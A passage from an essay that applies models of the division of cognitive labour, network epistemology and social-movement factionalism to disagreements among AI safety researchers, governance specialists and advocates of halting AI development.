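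A halt could also do harm. According to one commenter, some safety researchers hesitate to support one because a long pause might become unstable, the rules needed to enforce it might create a bureaucracy that stifles useful work, and governments may not agree to anything until they have seen a frightening demonstration. If governments do need such a demonstration, some work on advanced models would be a step towards a halt, provided the demonstration is safe.

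### The case for neglected approaches

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* claims that even people who think preparation is more likely to work than a halt should put their next dollar into a halt, because preparation already gets so much more money. A commenter went further and argued that donors should give more weight to how neglected an approach is than to how likely it seems to succeed.

Kitcher's return function supports this. Suppose nine chemists use X-rays, one builds models and an eleventh arrives. The newcomer would add about 1 percentage point to the chance of success by joining the X-ray team and nearly 6 by building models. Model-building would remain the better choice even if its maximum chance of success were 6 percent instead of 30. Under these assumptions, a large enough funding gap outweighs a difference in how promising two approaches are, and halt advocacy gets far less money than technical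 research.

If approaches need a critical mass, a donor who gives a little to every neglected idea may achieve almost nothing, and would do better to pay for one complete team. An approach can also be neglected because people have examined it and found it hopeless or harmful, so funders need a reason besides neglect to think it could work.

People can't always move to where one more person would help most. Viola objects that scientists in Kitcher's model change methods freely, while real ones need time, equipment and retraining. He suggests that a community that wants variety should create it through training and hiring. In AI safety, that would mean funding some training programmes to prepare newcomers for treaty verification or political campaigning, since a grant to an organisation that can't find staff adds little, however neglected its work is.

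### Whether diversity trumps ability

Kitcher's argument is about how many people should work on each approach. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, examined who should be in a group that works on one problem. They concluded that "diversity trumps ability", meaning that a random selection of capable people can beat a selection of the best.

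A small example shows why this can happen. Suppose an engine can have design A, B or C, worth 10, 20 and 30 points. Ann can turn A into C but can't improve B, and Bob can turn B into C but can't improve A. Starting from a random design, Ann averages 26.7 points and Bob 23.3. Two people who think exactly like Ann still average 26.7, because neither can improve B. Ann and Bob together always reach C, so they average 30.

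Hong and Page tested the idea with a simulation. They arranged 2,000 random values between 0 and 100 in a circle and defined each problem solver by three step lengths between 1 and 12. A solver looks ahead by each of its steps in turn, moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when no step helps. In a group, each solver starts where the last one got stuck. Working together, ten random solvers averaged 94.5, and the ten with the best individual scores averaged 92.6. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. But the random solvers were almost as able as the best ones. In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 on its own and the worst 84.3.

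Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which rests on four main assumptions:

- Wherever a solver starts, it never ends up with a worse solution.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Whenever the group has not yet reached the best solution, at least one solver in the population can improve on the current one.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

Solvers are drawn at random from this population, with repeats allowed. Under the theorem, for some group size, a random group beats an equally large group made up of the best individuals from a larger random draw.

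In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both the theorem's proof and its use. She found that the theorem is false as stated unless every solution has a different value, and argued that it is trivial once corrected. Her illustration uses a die to choose among six different solvers. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a group containing all six, who by assumption always find the best solution together. The best fifty from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly be copies of the same solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. Nobody can hire fifty copies of one applicant, so Thompson concluded that employers can learn nothing from the theorem. Real people who think alike can also divide the work, whereas copies of one algorithm would all do the same work.

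Thompson also reran the simulation with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These groups did worse than the typical random group, which she took as evidence that randomness rather than diversity had produced the result. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) defends the original interpretation and calls for clearer measures of diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* dismisses her mathematical criticisms as "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to whether the theorem is valid, but values her point about randomness. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) sides with Thompson, because the conclusion follows from assumptions that may not be true of real groups.

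The theorem seems valid once it excludes ties. But it implies only that a group with every necessary skill beats a group that lacks one, and the difficulty for an employer is knowing which skills are necessary.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, reproduced the simulation, and the random group won in 97.6 percent of 1,000 runs. They also report that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones, which undermines Thompson's argument about randomness. But they noticed that the "best" solvers were merely lucky. The values around the circle are random, so a solver that does well on one circle is no more likely than others to do well on the next. When they made neighbouring values similar, skill carried over from one problem to another, and groups of experts usually beat more diverse groups. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group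 problem solving* concludes that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show when diversity beats ability.

Lab safety researchers expect experience with today's models to carry over to more capable ones, in which case funders should value a record of success. But many halt advocates expect superintelligence to differ so much that methods that work now will fail. If they are right, the leading experts on current models may be little better prepared than other capable people, and a team with more varied ideas would be worth more.

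### Searching an unknown landscape

Both models so far assume that the possible approaches are known from the start. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, modelled scientists who have to discover them. Each place on the model's map is a way of doing research, and its height represents the importance of what a scientist would learn there. The map has two peaks, and the simulated scientists can see only the places next to their own.

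Some of these scientists, the controls, ignore everyone else and try to climb. Followers move to a neighbouring place that someone has already tried and found better. Mavericks prefer places that nobody has tried. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg, 2010) reports that 400 mavericks visited 90 percent of the worthwhile places within 200 rounds, while 400 followers visited only 17 percent in 1,000 rounds. Mavericks always found both peaks, but a group of 200 followers found both in 12 percent of runs.

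In the model, a few mavericks could make a group of followers much more productive. When mavericks were between 2 and 10 percent of a mixed community, they tripled and then quadrupled the number of places it explored, largely by opening up areas that followers would otherwise have avoided. But communities of only mavericks did better still, usually even when each maverick used ten times as many resources as a follower. The model therefore supports originality more than a division of labour between pioneers and followers.

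In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) argued that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy, and that errors had led Weisberg and Muldoon to their conclusions about dividing labour. They also extended the model and found reason to doubt that scientists benefit from learning from one another when the problem is complex.

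The results depend a good deal on the rules. As Weisberg describes them, a follower stops for good if others have already tried all the neighbouring places and none is better, while a maverick that takes a bad step goes back and tries a new direction. Some of the mavericks' advantage may come from this ability to recover rather than from originality itself.

In later models, variety helps only under certain conditions. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributes the earlier result that all-maverick communities do best to implausible modelling choices. In her alternative model, a mixture of explorers and followers does help, with one restriction. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, finds that variety and learning from others help only on sufficiently difficult problems. Alignment is probably difficult enough, but a funder can't infer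 from that how many mavericks to support.

### Failure without a second try

Much technical safety research fits these models fairly well. Different groups can look for signs of deception inside an AI system, train it to be honest and design ways to contain it, all at the same time. If one project fails, the others can continue, and the main loss is usually time and money. Some governance work is similar, since countries can try different audit rules and copy those that work.

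In safety research, unlike in the chemists' problem, a wrong answer may look right. Kitcher assumes that the chemists can tell whether a proposed structure is correct, though he admits elsewhere that ingenuity can keep a false theory plausible. A safety method can pass every test on current models and fail on a more capable one. If companies accept the first method that appears to work, funding more methods also raises the chance of accepting a bad one. Part of the effort should therefore go to trying to break the proposed methods.

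Urgency can also weaken the case for splitting effort. In another of Kitcher's models, a community that splits its effort between two rival theories must wait for one of them to overcome its problems. Suppose one theory has a 55 percent chance of being true, the other has a 45 percent chance, and a true theory has an even chance of overcoming its problems. Splitting is then better unless the delay destroys more than 80 percent of the answer's value. Delay wouldn't destroy that much for most scientific questions, but if superintelligence arrives within a few years, an answer that comes afterwards could be worthless.

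The models fit worst where a single failure could be irreversible. Kitcher's chemists can fail and keep working, Hong and Page's solvers check a solution before they adopt it, and Weisberg's mavericks can step back. A company that loses control of a superintelligence may be unable to recover. The chemists also need only one of their many attempts to succeed, whereas one failure with superintelligence could be catastrophic even if every other attempt succeeds.

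Suppose five companies each build a superintelligence, each with a 5 percent chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. If they use different methods and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 23 percent. If they all use the same method and would fail in the same circumstances, it is 5 percent. Independent errors make an average more accurate, but in this case they raise the chance of catastrophe. A halt advocate can therefore welcome twenty rival alignment projects and still object to five companies each testing its own approach by building a superintelligence.

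## How much to share and how stubborn to be

Dividing effort among rival approaches protects a community only while somebody keeps working on each of them. Kitcher's chemists knew from the start how good their methods were, but researchers who must learn this as they go may abandon the better approach after a few disappointing results. Once nobody works on it, no new results can change their minds. Zollman (2009) modelled this danger in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* and concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning a variety of approaches that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then gives way to agreement.

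### How a group drops the better option

In Zollman's model, researchers choose between two methods with unknown success rates. Each researcher starts with an opinion of each method, which works like a record of α successes and β failures in imaginary tests. The researcher expects the method to succeed α/(α + β) of the time. In each round, researchers test whichever method they think is better and see their own results and those of their contacts. If these include s successes in n tests of a method, the estimate for that method becomes (α + s)/(α + β + n).

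Suppose method A really succeeds 60 percent of the time and method B 50 percent. Three researchers run ten tests each, and everyone sees all the results:

| | Starting record for A | Starting record for B | First ten tests | New record for A | New record for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | A succeeds 3 times | 11 of 25 (44%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Omar | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | A succeeds 5 times | 11 of 25 (44%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |
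| Jan | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | B succeeds 5 times | 10 of 24 (42%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

Ruth and Omar were unlucky. Method A should have succeeded about 12 times in their 20 tests, and the chance of 8 or fewer successes was only about one in eighteen. Given this evidence, all three researchers now sensibly prefer B, so nobody tests A in the second round, even though it is the better method. Their estimates of A stay at 42 to 44 percent while their estimates of B settle near 50. They will go back to A only if B's overall record falls below A's, which becomes less likely with every round.

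Now suppose Ruth and Omar see Jan's results but not each other's. Omar's record for A is 8 of 15, or 53 percent, so he keeps testing it. If results are average from then on, Jan, who sees everyone's results, will return to A after three more rounds, and Ruth will then learn about A from Jan's tests. A firmer starting opinion would also have kept Omar testing A. If he had begun with a record of 60 successes in 100 imaginary tests, the bad results would have lowered his estimate only to 57 percent, even if everyone had shared all their results.

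### Few contacts, firm opinions or both

Zollman simulated groups like this with success rates of 50 and 49.9 percent and 1,000 tests per researcher in each round. He compared three networks. In the first, the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. The second added a central person linked to everyone in the ring, and the third linked everyone to everyone. When starting opinions were weak, the ring agreed on the better method most often and the fully connected group least often. Zollman also tried every possible network of up to six people and found that networks with more links did worse on average.

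He then made the starting opinions firmer, until some counted as much as thousands of imaginary tests. The fully connected group improved while the ring got worse, and with the firmest opinions the fully connected group was by far the best. In the ring, too little evidence reached each person to overcome a firm opinion, so many groups still disagreed when the simulation stopped after 10,000 rounds. Some might have agreed eventually, but an answer that takes so long is of little use to a community. Limited sharing and stubbornness can each keep people from abandoning a good idea after unlucky early results, but together they can also keep people from abandoning a bad idea when the evidence is against it.

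### Thirty years without antibiotics

Zollman's historical example is research into the cause of stomach ulcers. Two bacteriologists suggested in 1875 that bacteria cause ulcers, and others began to blame excess acid at about the same time. Both theories had support until 1954, when Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. He concluded that earlier sightings had come from contaminated samples, and most researchers abandoned the bacterial theory.

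Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979. His collaborator Barry Marshall drank a solution containing them to convince sceptical colleagues, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The two won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Zollman thinks doctors would have lost less time if fewer people had read Palmer's study, or if supporters of the bacterial theory had been more stubborn. He adds that doctors might still be arguing about the theory if both had been true.

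The case fits the model imperfectly, because Palmer's error came from his method rather than bad luck. He used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly (Warren used a different one), so other laboratories could have repeated his study many times and made the same mistake. Also, not everyone gave up on the bacterial theory. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, reportedly with great success, but he could not publish his results and the authorities eventually fined him. His persistence was not enough, because his evidence did not reach the people who could have used it.

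### When less sharing helps

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran an earlier version of Zollman's model with many more settings. In this version, everyone knows that one method succeeds half the time, but not whether the other is slightly better or slightly worse. With ten researchers each running 1,000 tests per round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51 percent of the time, and it vanished at 52.5 percent.

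The ring's advantage was larger when researchers ran fewer tests per round and smaller when there were more researchers. Limited sharing therefore helps mainly when the problem is hard, meaning the group is small, data are scarce and the methods are nearly equally good. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to share less in this situation, when researchers most need information. They would rather researchers kept testing both methods, or needed more data before accepting a conclusion.

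Experiments with people give mixed results. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, describe one in which teams of six developed technologies that built on earlier ones. Teams whose members all saw every innovation failed to reach the most advanced technologies, while less connected teams were much more likely to succeed. But they also cite a 2012 study in which groups with fewer connections generally did worse at solving problems.

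Technical AI safety has some features of a hard problem, since the field is fairly small and nobody knows which approach will work on much more capable systems. Some separation between research groups is therefore easier to defend than it would be in a field with plentiful data. But the best amount of separation is unclear, because nobody knows which of the model's settings correspond to AI safety.

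### Stubborn work and flexible beliefs

In most of these models, researchers always test the method they believe in, so only those with stubborn beliefs stick with the same method. *The Mix Matters*, by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, models stubbornness in belief and in work separately. Its simulated researchers share all their data, then either ignore one another's opinions or move towards them. Some always test their favourite method, and others occasionally test the alternative.

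When researchers tested only the method they favoured, groups whose members ignored one another's opinions found the better method more often. Researchers who averaged their opinions all ended up testing the same method, so misleading results could convince the whole group. But when each researcher had a 0.5 percent chance per round of testing the other method, both kinds of group did equally well. In another version, researchers kept testing a method until the other had looked better for a set number of rounds. Ignoring other opinions still helped when that number was 10. When it was 50, a group of ten that ignored other opinions was right 95.7 percent of the time, compared with 93.1 percent for a group that took them into account.

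Researchers, like Kitcher's chemists, can doubt their own approach and still work on it. This is harder for campaigners, because few people will donate to a movement whose leader says it is probably wrong.

People who act in their own interest tend to explore too little for the good of the group, so someone else usually has to support exploration. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) analyses people who each make a short series of choices and can learn from what came before. Each person has a reason to experiment within their own series, but the group typically still explores too little, and its losses from missing the best option keep growing.

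Wu and O'Connor compared several ways to keep a variety of approaches alive, together with the harm each can do:

| Source of variety | How it can help | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Less communication | Misleading results reach fewer people | Everyone learns more slowly, and the group may split |
| Stubbornness or mild bias towards one's own view | Unpopular methods get a longer test | Strong bias can split the group permanently |
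| Grants for unpopular research | Some people stay on each method | Those people risk their careers on unlikely discoveries |
| Moderate distrust between groups | Agreement comes more slowly | Strong distrust blocks useful evidence |
| Secret company research | Outsiders have less evidence and explore for longer | Only the company benefits, and outsiders may stay wrong |
| Ignoring marginalised researchers | Those researchers learn from everyone | It is unjust, and the group that ignores them may stay wrong |

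Wu and O'Connor favour grants, especially from funders who coordinate their grants, protect laboratories that do unpopular work and compensate researchers for the extra risk. They also suggest lotteries among good proposals when experts disagree about which is most promising. These measures have an advantage over secrecy and distrust because everyone can still see all the results. But in AI safety, the blind spots of the dominant funder, Coefficient Giving, could determine which unpopular approaches survive.

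### When distrust blocks the evidence

O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, modelled communities in which everyone shares all their data but trusts results less when they come from people with different beliefs. If d is the gap between two people's beliefs, measured from 0 to 1, and m is the strength of distrust, the listener moves only a fraction 1 − dm of the way to the belief that full trust would justify. In the simpler version of the model, the listener ignores the other person completely once dm reaches 1.

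Suppose a new method succeeds 60 percent of the time, and researchers know only that its success rate is either 60 or 40 percent. An optimist thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the higher rate is the true one, and a sceptic thinks there is a 20 percent chance. The optimist tests the method ten times, gets seven successes and becomes 88 percent confident. If the sceptic fully trusted these results, her confidence would rise to 56 percent and she would start testing the method herself. But if m is 2, she gives the results a fifth of their full weight, and her confidence rises to 27 percent. She and the optimist are now 61 points apart, so she ignores everything the optimist finds from then on.

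Small differences at the start can decide the outcome. In O'Connor and Weatherall's own example, the sceptic starts at 30 percent and reaches 45 after the same seven successes. By their formula, she would still listen a little, and three more rounds of average results would take her just past 50 percent, when she would test the method herself.

Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half of the simulated communities split permanently, 40 percent agreed on the better method and 10 percent agreed on the worse one. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on the settings chosen. The more informative result is that every community eventually agreed when there was no distrust, and more people ended up with the false belief as distrust grew. Even distrust too mild to cause a permanent split made agreement take two or three times as long on average.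 Outcomes were usually worse when people treated a distrusted colleague's results as a reason to believe the opposite.

None of these simulated researchers is dishonest or incompetent. O'Connor and Weatherall think something similar may have happened among doctors who disagree about whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Both sides want to help patients, but one regards the other as quacks and is suspected in turn of serving insurers or industry.

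Ignoring a source can still be wise. Tobacco companies once funded research to mislead people, and in models that include a similarly biased participant, communities do better if they can learn to discount that participant. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose results persistently differ from most others', rather than distrusting sources just because their opinions differ from one's own. In AI safety, a reader would then check whether outside groups can reproduce an AI company's results instead of dismissing them just because the company wants to build superintelligence. Checking takes more effort than looking at who funded the work, and it is impossible if the company withholds its data.

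Distrust can also spread from one question to another. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) extends the model to people with beliefs on several separate questions, and shows how they can split into factions whose members agree across those questions. For example, a halt advocate might discount a lab researcher's evidence about deception in AI because the two disagree about China. If many people did this, a person's view on one question would predict their view on the other, even if the questions were unrelated.

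### Sharing theories as well as predictions

*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) examines what people need to tell one another. In its simulation, scientists weigh two old theories of combustion, one that burning releases a substance called phlogiston and the other that burning takes up oxygen. Eight scientists measure how much gas a burning substance takes up, and eight measure how its mass changes. The mass measurements strongly support the oxygen theory.

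When the scientists shared only their predictions of what would happen if each theory were true, those who measured gas came to favour phlogiston and those who measured mass came to favour oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. The first group could not learn from predictions alone how much evidence the second group had against phlogiston.

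In Hallgren and colleagues' model, unlike in Zollman's, scientists make the same measurements whatever they believe, so early agreement doesn't cut off the evidence. This may be why their result seems to conflict with Zollman's warning about sharing too much. In AI safety, everyone can study a public incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but an approach that nobody funds produces no results. Sharing conclusions freely is therefore safer when the evidence comes from public incidents than when it depends on which approaches get funded.

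### What the models suggest about the factions

AI safety researchers already have some of the separation that Zollman's model favours, because they work in different institutions and write on different forums. An unpopular idea, such as a halt to AI development, can survive in a small circle long enough for its supporters to refine it. The separation helps most if some people belong to two circles and carry results between them. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that a neutral group review the Lyme evidence, because in their model both sides will listen to people with intermediate beliefs. A similar review of AI safety evidence would need members whom both lab researchers and halt advocates trust, and harsh labels for people in the middle make such members harder to find.

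In a model by Wu, people who read everyone's results but don't share their own reach the truth more often than the others, who have less evidence and so explore for longer. AI companies that read outside safety research and keep some of their own secret are in a similar position. Their safety researchers could end up better informed than halt advocates and governance specialists, who would have no way to check. Wu and O'Connor suggest making companies share research after a set period. For AI, such a rule would need exceptions for results that could help someone cause harm.

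Committed pessimists and optimists are useful if enough evidence would eventually change their minds. In the models, people who need thousands of results to give up a theory can save a good idea, but people whom no result would ever move can prevent agreement forever. The two kinds look alike from outside for years, and one way to tell them apart is to ask for their cruxes in advance.

These applications are most plausible for technical research, where different teams can try methods repeatedly and compare results. They are much less plausible for the dispute over a halt, because no government has tried one, so there is no record of successes and failures. They are weaker still for estimating the chance of extinction. The models also don't justify assuming distrust whenever debate fails to produce agreement, since the forecasters who argued for eight weeks in 2023 mostly understood each other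 and still disagreed.

### Agreement before a deadline

Most of these simulations give little weight to speed, so a group that finds the truth slowly still counts as a success. In an example from Rosenstock and colleagues with 100 researchers and success rates of 50 and 50.1 percent, the fully connected group was right 99.12 percent of the time and the ring was always right. But the fully connected group took 20 rounds on average, while the ring took 1,977. If a round lasted a week, the fully connected group would agree in under five months and the ring in 38 years.

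The trade-off depends on how likely the group is to miss its deadline. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a community that shares everything always agrees in time and is right 90 percent of the time, while a more divided one is right 99 percent of the time when it meets the deadline. If the divided community has a 20 percent chance of missing the deadline, and missing it is as bad as choosing wrongly, it will succeed only about 79 percent of the time. The divided community is the better choice only if its chance of missing the deadline is below about 9 percent. This is why people who expect superintelligence within a few years should accept less variety of opinion than people who expect it in 2100.

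Some factions lose more than others when the community fails to agree. Without an agreement, companies can keep building more capable AI, which suits accelerationists and is what halt advocates most want to prevent. Halt advocates therefore have good reason to want an early decision. Someone who thinks a badly designed halt could do lasting harm has a reason to wait for better evidence, but should count the AI that companies build in the meantime as a drawback of waiting.

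A community can limit the delay by separating its researchers for a fixed time. Wu and O'Connor describe how the Event Horizon Telescope project had four teams produce images of a black hole in isolation, using different methods. The teams compared their images only at the end, and the similarity made a shared mistake less likely. AI safety groups could work in the same way when testing whether a model is deceptive, with an agreed date for comparing results and a rule for what to do if they differ.

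People can also agree on what to do before they agree on what is true. If a decision is easy to reverse, such as which audit method to require, a government can adopt the most promising option and pay a few researchers to keep testing the others. Building a superintelligence may be impossible to reverse, so the community would have to do most of its exploring before the deadline. It would also have to agree beforehand whether companies should stop or go ahead if it is still divided by then.

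## Whether division weakens a movement's influence

A community that maintains its disagreements to improve its judgement may lose influence with people in power. Officials who hear contradictory advice from experts have an excuse to do nothing. Quarrels also take time that campaigners could spend persuading outsiders, and they give opponents statements to quote. A company that opposes a halt to AI development can point to the safety researchers on its staff, while critics of those researchers can quote halt advocates who call the researchers' work a fig leaf.

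### Three sides and many sects

*The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 LessWrong essay, argues that people find the AI debate harder to follow than those over abortion or gun control because it has three sides instead of two. The essay calls them doomers, boosters and realists. Realists worry about what powerful people in technology companies or hostile governments will do with AI. On almost every question, two of the groups disagree with the third. Doomers and realists agree that AI poses serious risks, realists and boosters agree that extinction should not be a big worry now, and boosters and doomers agree that human-level AI could arrive within years.

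The essay's main example is a public debate in which Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research threatens humanity's existence. Yann LeCun answered that the dangers were technical problems that engineers would solve. His debate partner, Melanie Mitchell, doubted that AI could become so powerful in the near term and worried more about lost jobs and disinformation. The essay's author found both of them persuasive but could not reconcile their arguments.

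One person's puzzlement is weak evidence about legislators. The essay also gives little support for uniting the safety factions, because two of its three sides are outside the safety community. Even if lab safety researchers, halt advocates and governance specialists all agreed, the public would still hear from LeCun and Mitchell.

A reader of the essay thought it had left out the most confusing position, held by company heads who say AI is very dangerous but build it as fast as they can. The reader found Yudkowsky's basic argument easy to grasp by comparison, since most people can see why building something smarter than yourself might be risky. If this reader is right, uniting behind the companies' position would confuse people more than the present disagreement does.

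A 2024 post, *Hot take*, says the movement is "way too sectarian" and that this makes a catastrophe more likely. Most of its examples are departures. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, Paul Christiano left and founded a research group whose evaluations team later became METR, and Jan Leike and his team left in 2024. The post also mentions a proposal to blacklist whoever had decided to give OpenAI $30 million. On this view, each group kept its principles but lost influence over the companies with enough money and computing power to build AGI. The post also says the groups raised the alarm too early and would lose credibility if nothing happened for eight years.

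Several readers disagreed. One argued that METR had changed how the big companies behave, and that the head of a regulator can set policy more directly than a mid-level executive at a company. Someone who worked at Google DeepMind confirmed that METR had influenced them personally. The author replied that companies would ignore or game outside testers once profits were at stake. Another reader doubted that opinions would or should converge, because the field is young and has no proven method to unite around.

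*Hot take* also predicted that Anthropic would lose relevance for lack of computing power. Two years later, the heads of rival companies were backing Amodei's call for a slower pace, so at least one of the splits lamented in the post produced great influence. Many halt advocates would add that this split also created another competitor in the AI race.

### Splits in other protest movements

The best-known evidence that splits do harm comes from the sociologist William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). According to Fuller's *What Works?* (2005), Gamson randomly selected 53 groups from the hundreds active in the United States between 1800 and 1945. He counted a group as successful if it gained most or all of the new advantages it sought, and 49 percent did. Groups that had suffered an internal schism were less likely to succeed, and a 1992 reanalysis by Frey and colleagues confirmed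 this. Fuller attributes this to factions competing for resources and fighting each other more than their opponents.

Gamson concluded that "the sorry reputation of factionalism is a deserved one". But Ghaziani and Kretschmer point out in *Infighting and Insurrection* (2019) that he measured only formal schisms. His study therefore cannot show what happens to groups whose members argue but stay together. Failure may also cause splits, because members of a losing group have more reason to blame one another and leave. With only 53 groups spread over a century and a half, it would be hard to separate this explanation from Gamson's.

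Gamson's finding is also about organisations that break apart, while the AI safety factions mostly belong to separate organisations already, so research on relations between groups offers a closer comparison. In *The success of protest groups*, Steedly and Foley (1979) analysed 53 American protest groups and found that those with many strong alliances tended to do better than those that acted alone. Groups that threatened to replace or destroy established ones usually failed. Halt advocates should expect similar resistance because they want to end the project for which investors value the AI companies so highly, even though they do not want to take over the companies themselves.

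Ghaziani and Kretschmer distinguish infighting, in which members of a movement argue over its aims or methods, from schism, in which some of them leave. Infighting can lead to schism but often doesn't. Robert Benford studied the campaign against nuclear weapons and found that disputes over how to present the issue stopped some organisations from mobilising and energised others. Other researchers in the 1980s and 1990s found that argument could make leaders more accountable or help a movement work out what it wanted, as long as its members had some way to handle the conflict.

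Organisational structure also affects whether a movement splits. Kretschmer notes that the centralised groups in Gamson's sample were the best at avoiding schism, while groups without a clear hierarchy were much more vulnerable. This is a concern for the AI safety community, where nobody can give orders. But research reviewed by Ghaziani and Kretschmer found that organisations split less when their members could join other groups and did not have to pass a test of ideological purity. The AI safety community mostly works this way, so a campaign to make everyone choose a side would remove one of its protections against splits.

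### Separate groups and separate audiences

The National Organization for Women, an American feminist organisation, split twice in its early years. A group of conservative members from Ohio walked out of a conference when the organisation decided to support abortion rights. Many members with ties to trade unions left over the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have overturned special legal protections for working women. In both cases, members who disagreed had been able to stay together until the organisation had to take a position.

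An alliance between lab safety researchers and halt advocates could break up in the same way. Both can sign a statement about the danger of extinction, but a legislator drafting a law has to know whether companies may continue to train larger models. If the allies have avoided this question, they will discover their disagreement only during drafting, and the legislator may feel misled. Open disagreement at least lets officials know in advance which measures each group is likely to support.

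The Ohio members later founded the Women's Equity Action League, which attracted women who cared about equality but were uneasy about issues like abortion. Some of them might otherwise have stayed out of the movement. Fuller finds a similar benefit in the civil rights movement. The NAACP fought cases in court, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee recruited young people who were willing to take risks, and the Congress of Racial Equality sponsored the Freedom Rides against segregated interstate transport. She doubts that any one organisation could have achieved what they achieved together, though she admits there is less systematic research on this point than on schisms.

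AI safety groups also reach different audiences. A safety researcher at a lab can persuade engineers who would ignore a protester, and a book that predicts everyone's death can reach people who would never read a technical standard. But the civil rights groups all wanted segregation to end. Reaching different audiences helps less when one group tells the public that companies can manage the danger and another says they can't.

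The same movement also provides evidence for the opposite view. The sociologist Doug McAdam concluded that factional disputes had drained once-effective civil rights groups of the "unity, energy, and resolve" they needed for protest. His account and Fuller's could both be right if having separate organisations helps a movement until they start to treat one another as the main enemy.

### Radicals who make moderates look reasonable

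Sociologists use the term radical flank effect for the way the presence of radicals in a movement can increase or reduce support for its moderates. Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, explains that whether a group counts as radical depends on how far outsiders accept its aims, language and tactics as legitimate.

Haines made the first systematic study of the effect, using the civil rights movement. In the 1950s, white authorities in the Deep South considered the NAACP so radical that they drove it underground. Then newer groups began to hold sit-ins and confront segregation directly, and the NAACP looked moderate beside them. According to Fuller's summary, contributions to the NAACP rose tenfold over the next several years. Officials also preferred to negotiate with moderates, who became bolder in their demands.

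A tenfold rise is large, but the sit-ins also put civil rights in the news every week, which could have brought in money even if donors had never compared the groups. In historical cases, the moderates' success may also come before the radicals' extreme tactics, since radicals sometimes adopt them because moderates are winning all the attention.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) avoided these problems in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, which reports two online experiments involving 2,772 Americans. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics independently and kept the second group's description the same.

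In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to the use of animals for food. Its members either marched peacefully and held teach-ins, or blocked traffic and threw blood and entrails over meat trucks, with some advocating violence against farmers. In the climate experiment, the group wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within one. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Average support for the moderate group was:

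| First group's aims and tactics | Animal rights (scale of 1 to 7) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics increased support for the moderates in both experiments. After reading about the stone-throwers, participants considered the moderate group less extreme, identified with it more and said they were more willing to act on its behalf. Participants' political party made no difference. Radical aims had no reliable effect on support for the moderates.

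The benefit was small. On average, radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.24 points on the seven-point scale and 3.8 points on the 100-point scale, both about 0.14 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly than one who had read about peaceful tactics only about 54 percent of the time. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the radicals themselves by 0.95 points, four times what the moderates gained.

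The moderates' gain also did not clearly help the cause. Participants who read about radical tactics were no more or less likely to say they would eat less meat, and there was no sign that the climate group's tactics reduced support for climate policy. Simpson and colleagues take this as reassurance that radicals do no wider damage. But the result would disappoint a campaigner who wants a law passed and not just a more popular organisation.

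Other experiments were less encouraging. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which extreme tactics, such as inflammatory language and blocking roads, made people less supportive of the cause itself. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments, one on a British campaign over university catering (485 participants) and one on an American campaign against fracking (455 participants). A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the British experiment and reduced support for the radicals in the American one.

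Surveys of 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway in November 2022 suggested that greater awareness of the group was associated with more support for the moderate Friends of the Earth two weeks later. The protest was disruptive but not violent.

### Halt advocates as a radical flank

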